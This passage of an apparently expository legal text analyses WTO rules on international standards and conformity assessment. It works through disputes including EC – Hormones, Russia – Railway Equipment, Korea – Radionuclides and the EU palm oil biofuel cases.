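*EC – Hormones*, decided four years before the sardines case, concerned the European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban under the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on food safety. Article 3.1 requires governments to base their measures on international standards, and Codex had standards for five of the six hormones in dispute.

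The panel treated "based on" as equivalent to "conform to". In its view, a food safety measure was based on a standard only if it gave the same level of protection. The Appellate Body rejected this reading in its January 1998 report. It reasoned that, in ordinary language, a rule can be based on a standard while adopting only some of its elements. The treaty also uses "based on" in some paragraphs and "conform to" in others, and the Appellate Body assumed that the negotiators had chosen the words deliberately.

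The Appellate Body also looked to the provision's purpose. The SPS Agreement treats harmonization, in which countries adopt the same rules, as a goal for the future. The panel's interpretation would have made Codex recommendations binding immediately, and the Appellate Body would not assume that governments had agreed to this without much clearer wording. It cited the principle that interpreters of an ambiguous treaty should prefer the meaning that is less onerous for the state it binds.

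Under this interpretation, a measure that fully follows a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A government that adopts only part of the standard loses the presumption, but a complainant still has to make a case against it. A government that wants more protection than the standard gives may depart from it. The Appellate Body called this an "autonomous right", not an exception to the duty to harmonize, so it required the complainants to make the initial case here too. It later applied the same reasoning to the burden of proof in *EC – Sardines*.

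### What stricter protection requires

Article 3.3 of the SPS Agreement sets conditions on a government's right to stricter protection. It appears to allow such protection on the basis of either a scientific justification or the government's own choice of a level of protection. The Appellate Body called the article "not a model of clarity" and concluded that a risk assessment, meaning an evaluation of the potential for harm, is required in both cases.

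The Appellate Body set fairly lenient requirements for this assessment, which need not find a minimum amount of risk or express everything in numbers. A government may use an assessment by another country or an international organisation, and may act in good faith on a minority view from qualified scientists. The assessment can cover what happens on real farms, including misuse of the drugs, as well as in a laboratory. But its results must reasonably support the measure, and the European evidence did not.

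Most of the studies of these hormones as growth promoters found them safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The EU also cited work by the International Agency for Research on Cancer showing that such hormones could cause cancer in general, but that work did not examine the small residues left in meat. There was almost no evidence on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate.

One expert advising the panel, Dr Lucier, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cancers would come from eating meat containing oestrogens used as prescribed. The Appellate Body noted that if his estimate was realistic, up to 371 of the EU's then 371 million inhabitants could get cancer from such meat. It still gave the estimate little weight because he had not studied the residues himself, and the studies that had done so reached the opposite conclusion.

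The EU's better argument was that farmers might misuse the hormones and inspectors might miss it. The panel had largely excluded such problems from risk assessment, which the Appellate Body called a fundamental legal error. But the EU had not assessed the danger. The closest evidence in the record was a conference paper that offered a framework for studying misuse but did not investigate how often it happened in the exporting countries or at Europe's borders. The ban therefore failed for lack of an adequate risk assessment, even though the EU was entitled to aim for more protection than Codex offered.

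The "rational relationship" that the EU unsuccessfully proposed in the sardines case also came from *EC – Hormones*. The Appellate Body had used the phrase for the link between a food safety measure and a risk assessment, where a government needs room to respond to uncertain science. In the sardines case, it required a closer link between a product regulation and an international standard, though it left open whether "based on" in the SPS Agreement and "as a basis for" in the TBT Agreement mean the same thing.

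A later round of the hormones dispute put more emphasis on national discretion. In November 2008, the EU told other members that the latest ruling required panels to ask whether coherent reasoning and respectable evidence supported the risk assessment, and did not let them choose the best science (WTO, 2008). This was the EU's account of a ruling it welcomed, but it is consistent with the Appellate Body's 1998 statements on minority scientific opinion.

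The TBT Agreement does not generally require a risk assessment, so a government that wants a stricter kettle rule than the international standard does not face the same legal test as Europe did over beef. Evidence that the standard leaves people at risk would still help the government's case.

### The advantage of following a standard

Article 2.5 gives governments a reason to follow a standard more closely than Article 2.4 requires. A regulation "in accordance with" the standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complainant must rebut that presumption. A government that follows the standard also doesn't have to notify the WTO in advance.

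The presumption in Article 2.5 applies only to regulations that pursue the aims named in Article 2.2, such as health and the prevention of deceptive practices. In the sardines case, consumer protection might have fitted that list, but fair competition probably would not have. The regulation must also be "in accordance with" the standard, which appears to be a stricter test than using it "as a basis for" the regulation under Article 2.4. If panels follow the distinction drawn in *EC – Hormones*, a regulation that adopts half a standard may satisfy Article 2.4 without qualifying for the presumption.

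The presumption also does not protect against a claim of discrimination. A country that adopted the international kettle standard in full but enforced it only against imports would breach Article 2.1, even if the regulation were not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The SPS Agreement gives broader protection, because a food safety measure that conforms to an international standard is presumed consistent with the relevant provisions of both that agreement and the GATT.

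Article 5 contains no equivalent presumption for testing, so harmonized tests have less legal protection than harmonized product rules. A government that follows an international guide on laboratory tests meets its duty under Article 5.4, but the treaty does not presume that its procedure is no stricter than necessary. The government can cite the guide as evidence, and a panel would probably take it seriously.

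A measure that departs from an international standard is not presumed to violate WTO rules. In *EC – Hormones*, the panel reasoned that because measures that conform to a standard are presumed to comply, the defendant must justify any other measure. The Appellate Body found no basis for this inference. Australia's plain packaging law could therefore survive a challenge without the presumption of compliance.

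### The objection about consent

Critics say that WTO rulings have given Codex and ISO standards, which are published as recommendations, much of the force of law without democratic consent. National legislatures do not vote on these standards, and before the treaties linked them to trade duties, a government that disliked one could usually ignore it. Under *EC – Sardines*, a standard can count as international even if it was adopted without consensus, and the duty to use it extends to older national laws. A government can therefore oppose a standard, lose the vote and still be required to use it. The delegates who approved the Codex sardine standard in 1978 had little reason to expect that it would one day be used to overturn a European regulation.

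Governments consented to the duty in Article 2.4 when they joined the WTO. The argument that they also consented to the content of later standards is less convincing, because no one could have read those standards in 1995. The Appellate Body was wary of creating obligations by implication. In *EC – Hormones* it refused to make Codex recommendations binding, and in *EC – Sardines* it stressed that standards bodies remain free to require consensus in their own procedures.

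Unequal participation strengthens the objection. The World Bank's *Who Writes the Rules?* reports that the average high-income country takes part in 228 international standards committees, while low-income countries take part in far fewer. A country that was absent when others wrote a standard has consented to its content only in a weak sense. In the sardines case, however, Peru, a developing country, used an international standard against one of the world's largest economies. Without the Codex standard, Peru would have had to rely on its claims about discrimination and unnecessary obstacles to trade, on which neither the panel nor the Appellate Body ruled.

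Those who think the rules leave governments enough room point to the exceptions. UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a training module from the UN's trade and development body, describes leaving members "adequate regulatory discretion" as one of the treaty's two broad purposes. The decisions give this view some support, because governments choose their own objectives and complainants have to prove that the standard would achieve them, which Mexico failed to do in the dolphin-safe label dispute.

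The EU lost the sardines case because it could not support its claim about what shoppers understood, and the hormones case because it had not studied the misuse of hormones that it feared. On this evidence, an international standard is weaker than a law but considerably stronger than advice. A government can reject a standard that would not meet its aim. It has much less room to do so if the standard would serve that aim just as well, even if its legislature prefers the national rule.

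The rulings therefore turn some political choices into arguments about evidence. Voters may want to keep hormones out of beef without waiting for proof of harm, but the SPS Agreement gives little weight to that preference alone. The TBT Agreement may leave more room because its list of legitimate objectives is open-ended, but a panel must still accept the objective as legitimate. Calling the standards "near-law" also overstates what a ruling can do, since Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing, and the United States and Canada responded with retaliatory tariffs.

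### Adoption and its effect on trade

How often governments follow international standards is hard to measure because the WTO's records capture departures from standards better than compliance. Governments need not notify the WTO in advance of a regulation that adopts a standard exactly, so the regulation may not appear in those records. Complaints in the TBT Committee have the same bias, since governments seldom complain about regulations that cause them no trouble. The trade concerns that Wijkström and McDaniels counted therefore cannot be used to calculate a rate of compliance.

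Researchers can also study adoption through records of the standards themselves. When countries publish equivalent standards for a product, a manufacturer can often make one version instead of several. Banque de France (2023), the French central bank, found that this harmonization affects a larger share of products than tariff changes do. This suggests that common standards have spread widely, though much of the work happens in industry committees and gets little political attention.

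Two central bank economists, Schmidt and Steingress (2022), provide the most useful estimate of the effect on trade in *No double standards*. They built a database that links equivalent standards in different countries, document by document, and estimated how trade between pairs of countries responded to the release of a harmonized standard. In their model, firms differ from one another and decide whether to adopt the standard. Adoption saves a firm the cost of adapting its product to each country and lets it produce on a larger scale.

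The study concluded that harmonized standards contributed up to 13% of the growth in global trade. An earlier version, *No Double Standards* (2019), found that the gains came both from existing exporters selling more and from new firms starting to export. The second effect is important for smaller companies, which are less able to pay for a separate version of a product in each market.

The 13% figure is an upper estimate. Industries also have more reason to agree on a common standard when they expect trade to grow, so part of any increase after harmonization might have happened anyway. Event studies can reduce this problem by comparing products and countries over time, but removing it entirely is difficult.

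A larger limitation for trade law is that the study covers voluntary standards, which companies often adopt because their customers want compatible products, without any government requiring it. The estimate therefore supports the assumption behind Article 2.4 that shared standards increase trade, but it does not show that Article 2.4 caused governments to share them. It also does not measure safety, and a weak common standard could increase exports while protecting consumers less well than the national rules it replaced.

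The gains do not reach every firm equally. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) reports that sales grew faster at companies in poorer countries that adopted voluntary standards than at companies in rich countries. Some of this difference may arise because companies that are already growing can more easily afford to adopt standards. The same report puts the cost of certification in developing countries at up to $425,000 per firm, which many small exporters could not pay even if their products already complied.

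In *International Standards Proliferate, Reshaping Global Economy* (2025), the World Bank therefore advises countries to align with international standards gradually, as their capacity grows, and to take a larger part in writing them as they become richer. Its model is Japan, which overcame a reputation for poor-quality exports after the Second World War by first copying foreign ideas and then improving on them. The exemption for developing countries in Article 12.4 allows this gradual approach.

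## How strict and how slow a test may be

A company that builds its product to an international standard still has to prove to each importing government that the product complies. McDaniels and Karttunen point out in *Trade, Testing and Toasters* (2016), a paper by WTO staff, that duplicated tests, delays and discrimination at this stage can add significantly to the cost of trade. To address these problems, Articles 5.1 and 5.2 of the TBT Agreement let a government test only as strictly as it needs to and require it to test promptly.

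### Adequate confidence

Article 5.1.2 bars governments from creating "unnecessary obstacles to international trade" through testing procedures, even unintentionally. A procedure may be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that products conform, taking account of the risks that non-conforming products would create. The same limit applies to how officials carry out the procedure, so a government can breach the article by applying a reasonable procedure too strictly.

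Article 2.2 sets the equivalent limit for product rules. To apply it, panels consider how far a rule achieves its objective, how much it restricts trade and how serious the consequences of failure would be. They then usually compare the rule with alternatives the complainant proposes. An alternative must restrict trade less, achieve the objective to an equivalent degree and be reasonably available to the government.

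Complainants have found it hard to show that a measure restricts trade more than necessary under Article 2.2. They failed in the disputes over clove cigarettes, dolphin-safe labels and plain packaging. In the last two, they could not show that their alternatives would protect dolphins or discourage smoking as effectively as the measures they challenged.

The Appellate Body adapted this method to testing in *Russia – Railway Equipment*, a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. *Russia — Measures Affecting the Importation of Railway Equipment and Parts Thereof* (Heike, 2021) treats the case as the one that clarified how Article 5 applies. In its report (WTO, *Russia*, 2020), the Appellate Body names three factors: whether the procedure gives adequate confidence, how strict it is, and how serious the consequences of non-conformity would be. A complainant can again propose alternatives.

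A product rule can pursue any legitimate objective, but under Article 5.1.2 a testing procedure may only serve to show that products meet the rule. The rule's aim still affects how strict the test may be, because it determines what could go wrong. A faulty railway wheel can derail a train, so a government can demand more proof about wheels than about the volume markings on a kettle.

Article 5.1.2 also refers to strictness, whereas Article 2.2 refers to trade restriction. The railway panel thought a procedure could be too strict without restricting trade as such. For example, a government might demand hundreds of pages of unnecessary paperwork that exporters manage to supply without losing sales.

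Under both articles the complainant has to make the initial case, whereas under the GATT's general exceptions the defending government must show that its measure is necessary. The Appellate Body called the alternatives a complainant proposes "conceptual tools" and asked only for enough detail to suggest that the cost would not be prohibitive or the technical difficulties too great. If the defending government thinks an alternative is impracticable, it then has to produce specific evidence.

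### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a country imports a million units of a product each year and can choose between three procedures. It can accept the supplier's own declaration that the product complies, require the declaration plus one test of the design by an independent laboratory, or have an independent laboratory test samples from every shipment.

In this hypothetical example, 2% of units are faulty under the first procedure, 0.6% under the second and 0.5% under the third. The table shows each procedure's yearly cost plus the harm from the faulty units, for three levels of average harm per faulty unit.

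| Procedure | Cost of procedure | Faulty units | Total cost if harm is $5 each | Total cost if harm is $200 each | Total cost if harm is $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's declaration | $50,000 | 20,000 | $150,000 | $4.05 million | $40.05 million |
| Declaration and one design test | $200,000 | 6,000 | $230,000 | $1.4 million | $12.2 million |
| Tests on every shipment | $650,000 | 5,000 | $675,000 | $1.65 million | $10.65 million |

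Inaccurate volume markings on a kettle might cause the $5 harm, and the supplier's declaration is then the cheapest choice overall. A failed safety cut-off might cause the $200 harm, if one faulty kettle in a thousand starts a fire that does $200,000 of damage. The design test is then worth its cost, but testing every shipment is worthwhile only when the average harm exceeds $450 per faulty unit, as it might for a gas heater.

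Article 5.1.2 does not require a cost-benefit calculation, and a panel would not decide the kettle case by one. Suppose a country tests every shipment for the safety cut-off and an exporting country proposes the single design test instead. The design test is less strict and presumably available, but it lets through 1,000 more faulty kettles a year. The importing country would argue that the design test is therefore not equivalent. The exporting country would reply that the treaty entitles the importing country to adequate confidence, not the greatest confidence that testing can provide. No ruling settles how close the two results must be. The exporting country's argument would be much stronger for volume markings, where 1,000 more faulty kettles would cause only $5,000 of harm.

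Failure rates are also harder to establish in practice. A government that has always tested every shipment may have no data on how suppliers would behave if it accepted their declarations. Evidence from countries that already accept declarations would help, although suppliers there may face stronger penalties for false ones.

### The 2024 guidelines

In March 2024 the TBT Committee adopted guidelines (G/TBT/54) to help regulators choose and design conformity assessment procedures. They took three years of work, according to ANAB's *WTO TBT Committee Adopts New Guidelines to Support Conformity Assessment* (2024). They recognise the role of standards and guides from CASCO, the ISO committee on conformity assessment, and mention international arrangements through which accreditation bodies recognise each other's work. ANAB, an American accreditation body, belongs to such arrangements, so it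 has a commercial interest in praising the guidelines.

The 2024 guidelines offer best practices and create no new duties, but they might still influence a dispute. In *US – Tuna II*, the Appellate Body treated the committee's Six Principles as an agreement between WTO members on the meaning of their treaty. A complainant could try the same argument with the guidelines, but would have to show that they bear specifically on a term such as "adequate confidence". General advice on good practice may be too broad for that. A government could more easily cite the guidelines as evidence that it chose its procedure with care.

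The committee has continued to work on how risk should affect the choice of assessment procedure. ANSI's *WTO TBT Committee to Host Thematic Sessions on Conformity Assessment* (2026) announced a session on how governments assess the risk of products and match procedures to it. For low-risk goods, the programme included the benefits of first-party assessment, in which the supplier checks its own product.

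European Union legislation offers a similar choice. A 2008 decision (available on the legal database Lexploria) gives lawmakers a "menu of modules" that runs from the least to the most stringent procedure, in proportion to the risk and the level of safety required. The European Commission's *Orientations for selecting and implementing the modules* (2009) adds that manufacturers should not face disproportionate procedures, and that all of the procedures lead to "the same level of conformity". If the EU imposed one of the stricter modules on a low-risk product, an exporter could quote this guidance against it. The EU would probably answer that each module achieves that level only for the products it suits.

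### The duties in Article 5.2

Article 5.2.1 requires governments to start and finish their procedures "as expeditiously as possible" and forbids them to make imports wait behind similar domestic goods. It sets no deadline in days, since a reasonable time for testing a kettle might be far too short for a locomotive.

Article 5.2.2 requires the testing body to keep applicants informed. The body must publish its standard processing time or tell applicants on request how long it expects to take. It must promptly check that an application is complete and tell the applicant about every gap. If the applicant asks, it must go as far as it can with an incomplete application. It must send the results as soon as possible, in enough detail for the applicant to correct any faults, and explain delays on request. These duties address a common frustration for exporters, who may otherwise hear only that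 their application is "under review".

Article 5.2.3 limits the information a government can demand to what it needs to assess conformity and set fees. A regulator could ask for a kettle's wiring diagram but would struggle to justify asking for a list of the manufacturer's customers. Article 5.2.4 requires governments to keep information about imports as confidential as information about domestic products. It also requires them to protect legitimate commercial interests, so a government that leaked foreign and domestic designs alike would still be in breach.

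Fees for testing imports must be equitable compared with those for similar domestic products and similar products from other countries (Article 5.2.5). The comparison allows for the cost of transport and communication, so a testing body can charge a distant factory more if its inspectors have to fly there. Article 5.2.6 forbids governments from placing testing facilities or selecting samples in ways that cause applicants unnecessary inconvenience. A country might therefore have to justify having its only approved kettle laboratory a thousand miles from its main port.

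When a manufacturer changes a product after approval, Article 5.2.7 limits the new assessment to what is necessary to determine whether there is still adequate confidence that the product complies. A kettle in a new colour should not have to repeat every electrical test, but one with a new heating element might have to repeat most of them. This limit could matter a good deal for products that change every few weeks, such as software and perhaps AI models.

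Article 5.2.8 requires a procedure for reviewing complaints and correcting mistakes, but it does not require a court or other independent body to decide the complaints. Article 5.3 preserves a government's right to make reasonable spot checks within its own territory, so officials can still check a product after approval.

### The railway inspectors who would not travel

Railway equipment was Ukraine's most valuable export to Russia in 2011, accounting for $3.2 billion of the $19.8 billion total, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Russian rules required annual factory inspections to confirm that certified products still complied. Between April 2014 and August 2015, after relations between the countries had collapsed, the Russian certification body issued 14 instructions suspending Ukrainian producers' certificates. It also returned applications for new certificates without considering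 them. The stated reason was that security concerns made it impossible to inspect factories in Ukraine (Sohlberg, 2020).

Ukraine complained to the WTO in 2015 about the way Russia had applied its annual inspection requirement to particular suppliers, but did not object to annual inspections as such.

#### A comparable situation

Article 5.1.1 requires a government to give foreign suppliers access to its testing procedures on terms no less favourable than those for domestic and other foreign suppliers "in a comparable situation". The panel accepted that the Ukrainian producers had received worse treatment, but found their situation was not comparable to that of suppliers elsewhere.

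The panel relied on press reports of unrest and anti-Russian feeling, a United Nations human rights report, Russian travel advice, the number of Russians visiting Ukraine, and a declaration by inspectors who refused to go. It did not accept Russia's claim that Ukraine restricted the entry of Russian men aged 16 to 60, because the evidence did not confirm it. Officials from Belarus, the EU, India, Kazakhstan and Pakistan had visited Ukraine during the period, but the panel thought Russians faced a particular danger. It gave the certification body a "margin of discretion" to weigh its employees' safety against the producers' interests, and ruled for Russia.

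The Appellate Body agreed with the panel's reading of Article 5.1.1 but not with how the panel applied it. The duty protects suppliers, so the evidence must concern those suppliers or the places where they operate. Much of the panel's evidence concerned Ukraine in general, and the UN report placed the armed conflict in Donbas and Crimea, where none of the suppliers' factories were. The Appellate Body also found no basis in Article 5.1.1 for a margin of discretion or for balancing inspectors' safety against market access.

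A threat to inspectors can still make a situation different, and a government does not have to wait until someone is hurt. Evidence about a whole country can also be enough if, for example, a war or natural disaster affects all of its territory. The Appellate Body rejected Ukraine's suggestion that situations are comparable unless they are "totally different", a phrase Ukraine had taken from *EC – Hormones*, where it concerned a differently worded SPS provision.

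The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding, which had favoured Russia, but did not find that Russia had breached Article 5.1.1. The panel had not established how dangerous it was to visit each factory, and Ukraine had not asked the Appellate Body to complete the analysis. More than four years after Ukraine complained, nobody had ruled on whether the inspectors could have visited safely.

#### Four alternatives to suspension

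Under Article 5.1.2, the panel found that suspending certificates contributed substantially to Russia's confidence in the products and that faulty equipment could derail trains. It also found that suspension severely restricted trade, though less than withdrawing the certificates would have. The outcome depended on whether Russia could have used a less strict measure.

Ukraine first suggested that Russia's certification body talk to the producers, who had offered private security for the inspectors. The panel replied that talks might still have ended in suspension. Ukraine also suggested letting officials from Belarus or Kazakhstan carry out the inspections, but it had no evidence that the Russian body could delegate its work to them. Its third proposal was that Russia accredit non-Russian experts. This was possible in theory because the relevant Russian rule did not mention nationality,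 but Ukraine gave too little detail to show that it would work. The Appellate Body left the panel's findings on these three alternatives in place.

The fourth alternative was an inspection away from the factory, which Russian rules already allowed if the previous inspection had found no faults and consumers had not complained. The panel required Ukraine to prove that each product met both conditions. The Appellate Body held that this standard was too strict. Ukraine only had to show that such inspections were a realistic option, and the panel should have considered whether their presence in Russia's own rules was enough. Russia would then have had to explain why they would not work. The Appellate Body therefore reversed the finding that Ukraine had failed to prove a breach of Article 5.1.2, but again lacked the facts to decide whether there had been one.

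This part of the ruling helps exporting countries because a government often knows far more than its opponent about its own testing system. The panel's approach would have let that government win while saying little about the system.

#### Certificates from Belarus

Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan belonged to a customs union with shared technical regulations, and some Ukrainian producers could seek certificates from Belarus or Kazakhstan. But Russia recognised those certificates only for products made inside the union, so it would accept a Belarusian certificate for a wagon built in Belarus but not for one built in Ukraine.

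*Russia* (2018), the WTO panel report, treated this as discrimination. The panel found that Russia had breached the GATT's most-favoured-nation and national treatment rules. It did not base the finding on Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, which covers product rules, or on the separate duties in Article 6 about accepting foreign test results. Russia argued on appeal that Ukraine had not properly identified or proved a general policy of non-recognition, but lost on each point.

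Ukraine also alleged that the suspensions, refusals and non-recognition were part of a single plan to keep its railway products out of Russia. The panel found too little evidence of one and thought other causes could explain the fall in trade. The Appellate Body upheld this finding. Even if Russia had suspended every certificate because it could not carry out inspections, that would not prove a coordinated ban unless the safety concern was a pretext.

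| Claim | Panel | Appellate Body |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended certificates, Article 5.1.1 | Breach not proved | Reversed, with no final answer |
| Two refused applications, Article 5.1.1 | Breach not proved | Reversed, with no final answer |
| Suspended certificates, Article 5.1.2 | Breach not proved | Reversed, with no final answer |
| Non-recognition of certificates from Belarus and Kazakhstan | Breach of the GATT | Russia's appeal rejected |
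| Systematic plan to block imports | Not proved | Upheld |

The Appellate Body also left in place the panel's findings under Article 5.1.2 on the refused applications, because Ukraine had offered no separate arguments against them. Neither side appealed the findings under Article 5.2.2.

The clearest result against Russia came from the oldest rules in the case. Showing that Russia treated identical certificates differently was easier than showing that its inspections were stricter than necessary.

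### A separate test for every variety of fruit

*Japan – Agricultural Products II*, decided in 1999, arose under the SPS Agreement. Japan banned American apples, cherries, walnuts and several other crops because they might carry the codling moth, whose larvae bore into fruit. Japan would lift the ban if the exporter showed that a treatment, usually fumigation with methyl bromide, killed the moth. But each variety needed separate approval, so an exporter with an effective treatment for Red Delicious apples had to run new trials before it could ship Galas.

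Japan argued that varieties might respond differently to fumigation, for example because some absorb more of the gas. The United States replied that no treatment approved for one variety had ever proved inadequate for another variety of the same fruit. The scientific experts advising the panel thought differences were possible in theory but had seen no evidence that they affected whether the treatment worked.

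The Appellate Body upheld the finding that Japan maintained its testing requirement for apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts without sufficient scientific evidence. The measure needed a rational or objective relationship to the evidence, and a theoretical possibility was not enough to establish one. Japan also could not defend the tests as a provisional precaution, because it had neither tried to obtain the missing evidence nor reviewed the measure within a reasonable time.

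The United States lost on one point, which resembles an issue in the later railway case. The panel had found that Japan could use a less restrictive test, which would measure how much gas each variety absorbed. The experts had suggested this test, but the United States had never argued for it. The Appellate Body reversed the finding because a panel may use experts to help it understand a complainant's case, but not to make that case for the complainant.

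Japan abolished the variety-by-variety requirement at the end of 1999 and agreed on new import conditions with the United States in 2001.

The ruling applies only partly to manufactured goods, because the TBT Agreement has no general requirement of sufficient scientific evidence. A complainant would have to argue under Article 5.1.2 that testing one model gave adequate confidence in similar ones. Years of identical results would be good evidence for that, and Article 5.2.7 makes the argument easier if the new model is a modified version of an approved one.

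### Four years without approvals

The European Union requires official approval before anyone can sell or grow a genetically modified crop. From June 1999 the system produced almost no final decisions. Several member states had declared they would block approvals until the EU adopted new rules on labelling and traceability. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay under the SPS Agreement in *EC – Biotech*.

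Annex C of the SPS Agreement requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium on approving genetically modified crops until August 2003 and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 individual applications the panel examined. The panel set no maximum period and judged a delay by whether there was a good reason for it, rather than by its length. Neither the prospect of better legislation nor general scientific uncertainty was a good enough reason to stop deciding cases under the existing law. The EU could take uncertainty into account by refusing a crop or attaching conditions to its approval.

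The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe, and it did not order the EU to approve them. The EU did not appeal. It had already resumed approvals in 2004, and it settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The United States requested permission to retaliate in 2008 but agreed to suspend the process. In 2015 the EU gave its member states more freedom to ban the cultivation of approved crops, so faster EU decisions did not necessarily allow farmers to plant them.

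Of the SPS rulings on testing, this one probably transfers best to the TBT Agreement. "As expeditiously as possible" in Article 5.2.1 is at least as demanding as "without undue delay", and the purpose is the same. Delay may even be harder to justify for manufactured goods, because a conformity assessment procedure checks a product against existing requirements, whereas approving a new crop involves a broad judgment about risk.

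### Extra radiation tests on Japanese food

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, South Korea tested Japanese food for radioactive caesium and iodine. If it found even a trace, the exporter had to test for other substances, including strontium and plutonium. Those tests can take weeks, which is a serious problem for fresh fish. In 2013 South Korea extended the extra testing and banned all fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures. Japan challenged the measures in *Korea – Radionuclides*, again under the SPS Agreement.

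Japan proposed that South Korea test only for caesium and reject food above 100 becquerels per kilogram. Caesium was the main contaminant from the Fukushima accident, so a low caesium level would normally mean that levels of the other radioactive substances were low too. In 2018 the panel found that Japan's proposal would keep consumers' exposure well below one millisievert a year, the numerical limit South Korea used, and that the extra tests restricted trade more than required. It also found that the tests discriminated against Japan, because food from other countries could contain similar levels of radiation.

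The Appellate Body reversed both findings in April 2019. South Korea aimed to stay below the numerical limit, to keep radiation in food at levels found in the ordinary environment, and to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The panel had accepted all three aims but had tested Japan's alternative mainly against the numerical limit. On discrimination, the panel had considered measured levels in food but neglected conditions in Japan that might contaminate food in future.

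The Appellate Body found errors in the panel's reasoning and did not complete the analysis, so Japan's claims failed without a final answer on whether South Korea's tests were necessary or discriminatory. Ukraine's claims later failed in much the same way. The ruling therefore did not approve the tests, although commentators often describe it that way. South Korea kept the ban and the extra tests. The main finding against it that survived was that it had not published its requirements in enough detail.

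The ruling gives governments considerable freedom to pursue food safety goals that they cannot express as a single number. It is uncertain how much of this freedom exists under Article 5.1.2 of the TBT Agreement. Under the SPS Agreement, a government chooses a level of protection and the test can be part of that protection, whereas under the TBT Agreement the product rule sets the level and the test only shows whether products meet it. If a country's only rule for a product were a limit on caesium, it would be hard to justify a strontium test as a way to gain adequate confidence that the product complied. The country would first have to adopt a rule on strontium, which another member could challenge under Article 2.2.

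In its discrimination ruling in the railway case, the Appellate Body held that national conditions mattered only if they affected the particular suppliers. A government that wanted to apply extra tests to every factory in a country would therefore need evidence that conditions there affected those factories.

### Certificates for palm oil

The disputes over EU biofuel rules arose under the TBT Agreement and the GATT. EU fuel suppliers can count biofuels towards renewable energy targets, but fuel from food or feed crops counts only up to a cap. Shimizu (2026) explains in *EU* that the rules classify palm oil as having a high risk of indirect land-use change, which brings a stricter cap and a phase-out. Indirect land-use change happens when fuel crops take over existing farmland and farmers clear forest elsewhere to grow food. A producer can avoid the phase-out by having its palm oil certified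 as low-risk.

Malaysia won a panel ruling in 2024 and Indonesia won a similar one in January 2025. Neither panel rejected the EU's basic aim. In the Indonesian case, the panel upheld the high-risk classification but found flaws in how the EU had implemented it, according to UkrAgroConsult's *EU set to revise palm oil-based biofuel rules following WTO ruling*. The Malaysian Palm Oil Board's *Palm News* (2026) reports that the panel found the EU had not properly reviewed the data behind the classification, and that the criteria for low-risk certificates and the EU's application of them had shortcomings. The panel also found discrimination in favour of European crops such as rapeseed, and found that a French fuel tax discriminated against palm oil.

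Certification was the exception that made a general classification fairer to individual producers. A farmer who had expanded production without clearing forest needed a workable way to prove it. If the criteria are unclear or the procedure does not work, a producer who cleared no forest is treated the same as one who did.

The EU had until 1 January 2026 to comply in the Malaysian case, according to a status report published by the WTO Center, and until 24 February in the Indonesian case, according to Palm Oil Magazine's *Indonesia Presses EU to Honor WTO Decision on Palm Oil Trade Dispute* (2026). It missed both deadlines. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) reported that the European Commission had completed its data review on 20 January and consulted the public on amendments until 18 February. *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting*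 (2026) said that the Commission adopted the amendments on 10 April "to ensure compliance in this dispute".

Because of the new data, the amendments would also have classed soybean oil as high-risk, and the EU would have phased it out as a biofuel ingredient by 2030. Palm oil producers may have welcomed this. Biomass Magazine's *European Parliament rejects proposal to classify soybean oil as high ILUC risk* reports that the Parliament voted to reject the amendments on 8 July and that the EU's biodiesel industry applauded the vote. The European Union's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) informed other WTO members of the Parliament's objection.

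The environmental group T&E warned that the vote could expose the EU to billions of euros a year in retaliation, according to Biofuels International's *EU Parliament biofuels blunder could expose EU to billions a year*. T&E wanted the amendments to pass, so it had reason to stress the danger. WTO rules would also limit any retaliation to the value of the trade Indonesia or Malaysia had lost.

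## Accepting another country's test results

Even a quick test that is no stricter than necessary can waste money if a competent laboratory abroad has already done it. Articles 2.7 and 6 of the TBT Agreement address this repetition. Their wording is much weaker than Article 5's, so most progress has come from negotiation and from private arrangements between the bodies that supervise laboratories.

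### Four kinds of acceptance

People often use "recognition" to mean several different things. Suppose a company makes kettles in country A and wants to sell them in country B, which requires kettles to have a resettable switch that turns them off when they boil dry.

The two countries could adopt the same rule, which is called harmonization. The company can then sell one design in both places, but country B may still insist on testing it again.

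Country A might instead require a fuse that cuts the power permanently. If country B decides that the fuse protects people as well as its own switch does, it can admit kettles with fuses. This is called equivalence, and Article 2.7 covers it.

Under Article 6.1, country B keeps its rule that the kettle must have the resettable switch, but it accepts a test report on the switch from a laboratory in country A.

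Finally, country B could admit that laboratory to its own certification system on the same terms as domestic laboratories, as Article 6.4 encourages. The laboratory might then award country B's safety mark.

| | Rule the kettle must meet | Who tests it | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonization | The shared rule | Country B may still test | Articles 2.4 and 5.4 |
| Equivalence | Country A's rule | Usually a body in country A | Article 2.7 |
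| Acceptance of results | Country B's rule | A laboratory in country A | Article 6.1 |
| Admission of a laboratory | Country B's rule | A laboratory in country A, inside country B's system | Article 6.4 |

Most mutual recognition agreements between governments cover only test results and certificates. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) uses "mutual recognition" more broadly, for the principle that a product sold lawfully in one country can be sold lawfully in the others. That principle is closer to equivalence, and it requires much more trust from the importing country, which has to rely on the foreign legislature as well as the foreign laboratory.

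Japanese law contains examples of the two narrower kinds, both available on Japanese Law Translation. One statute lets ministers accredit bodies in Japan to test exports against a foreign country's rules under a recognition agreement. The industrial standards law has a section on accredited certification bodies abroad.

### How firm the duties are

Article 2.7 requires governments to give "positive consideration" to accepting a foreign rule as equivalent, "provided they are satisfied" that it adequately fulfils the aims of their own rule. A government breaches this duty if it refuses to examine the foreign rule, but probably not if it examines the rule and rejects it for a sensible reason.

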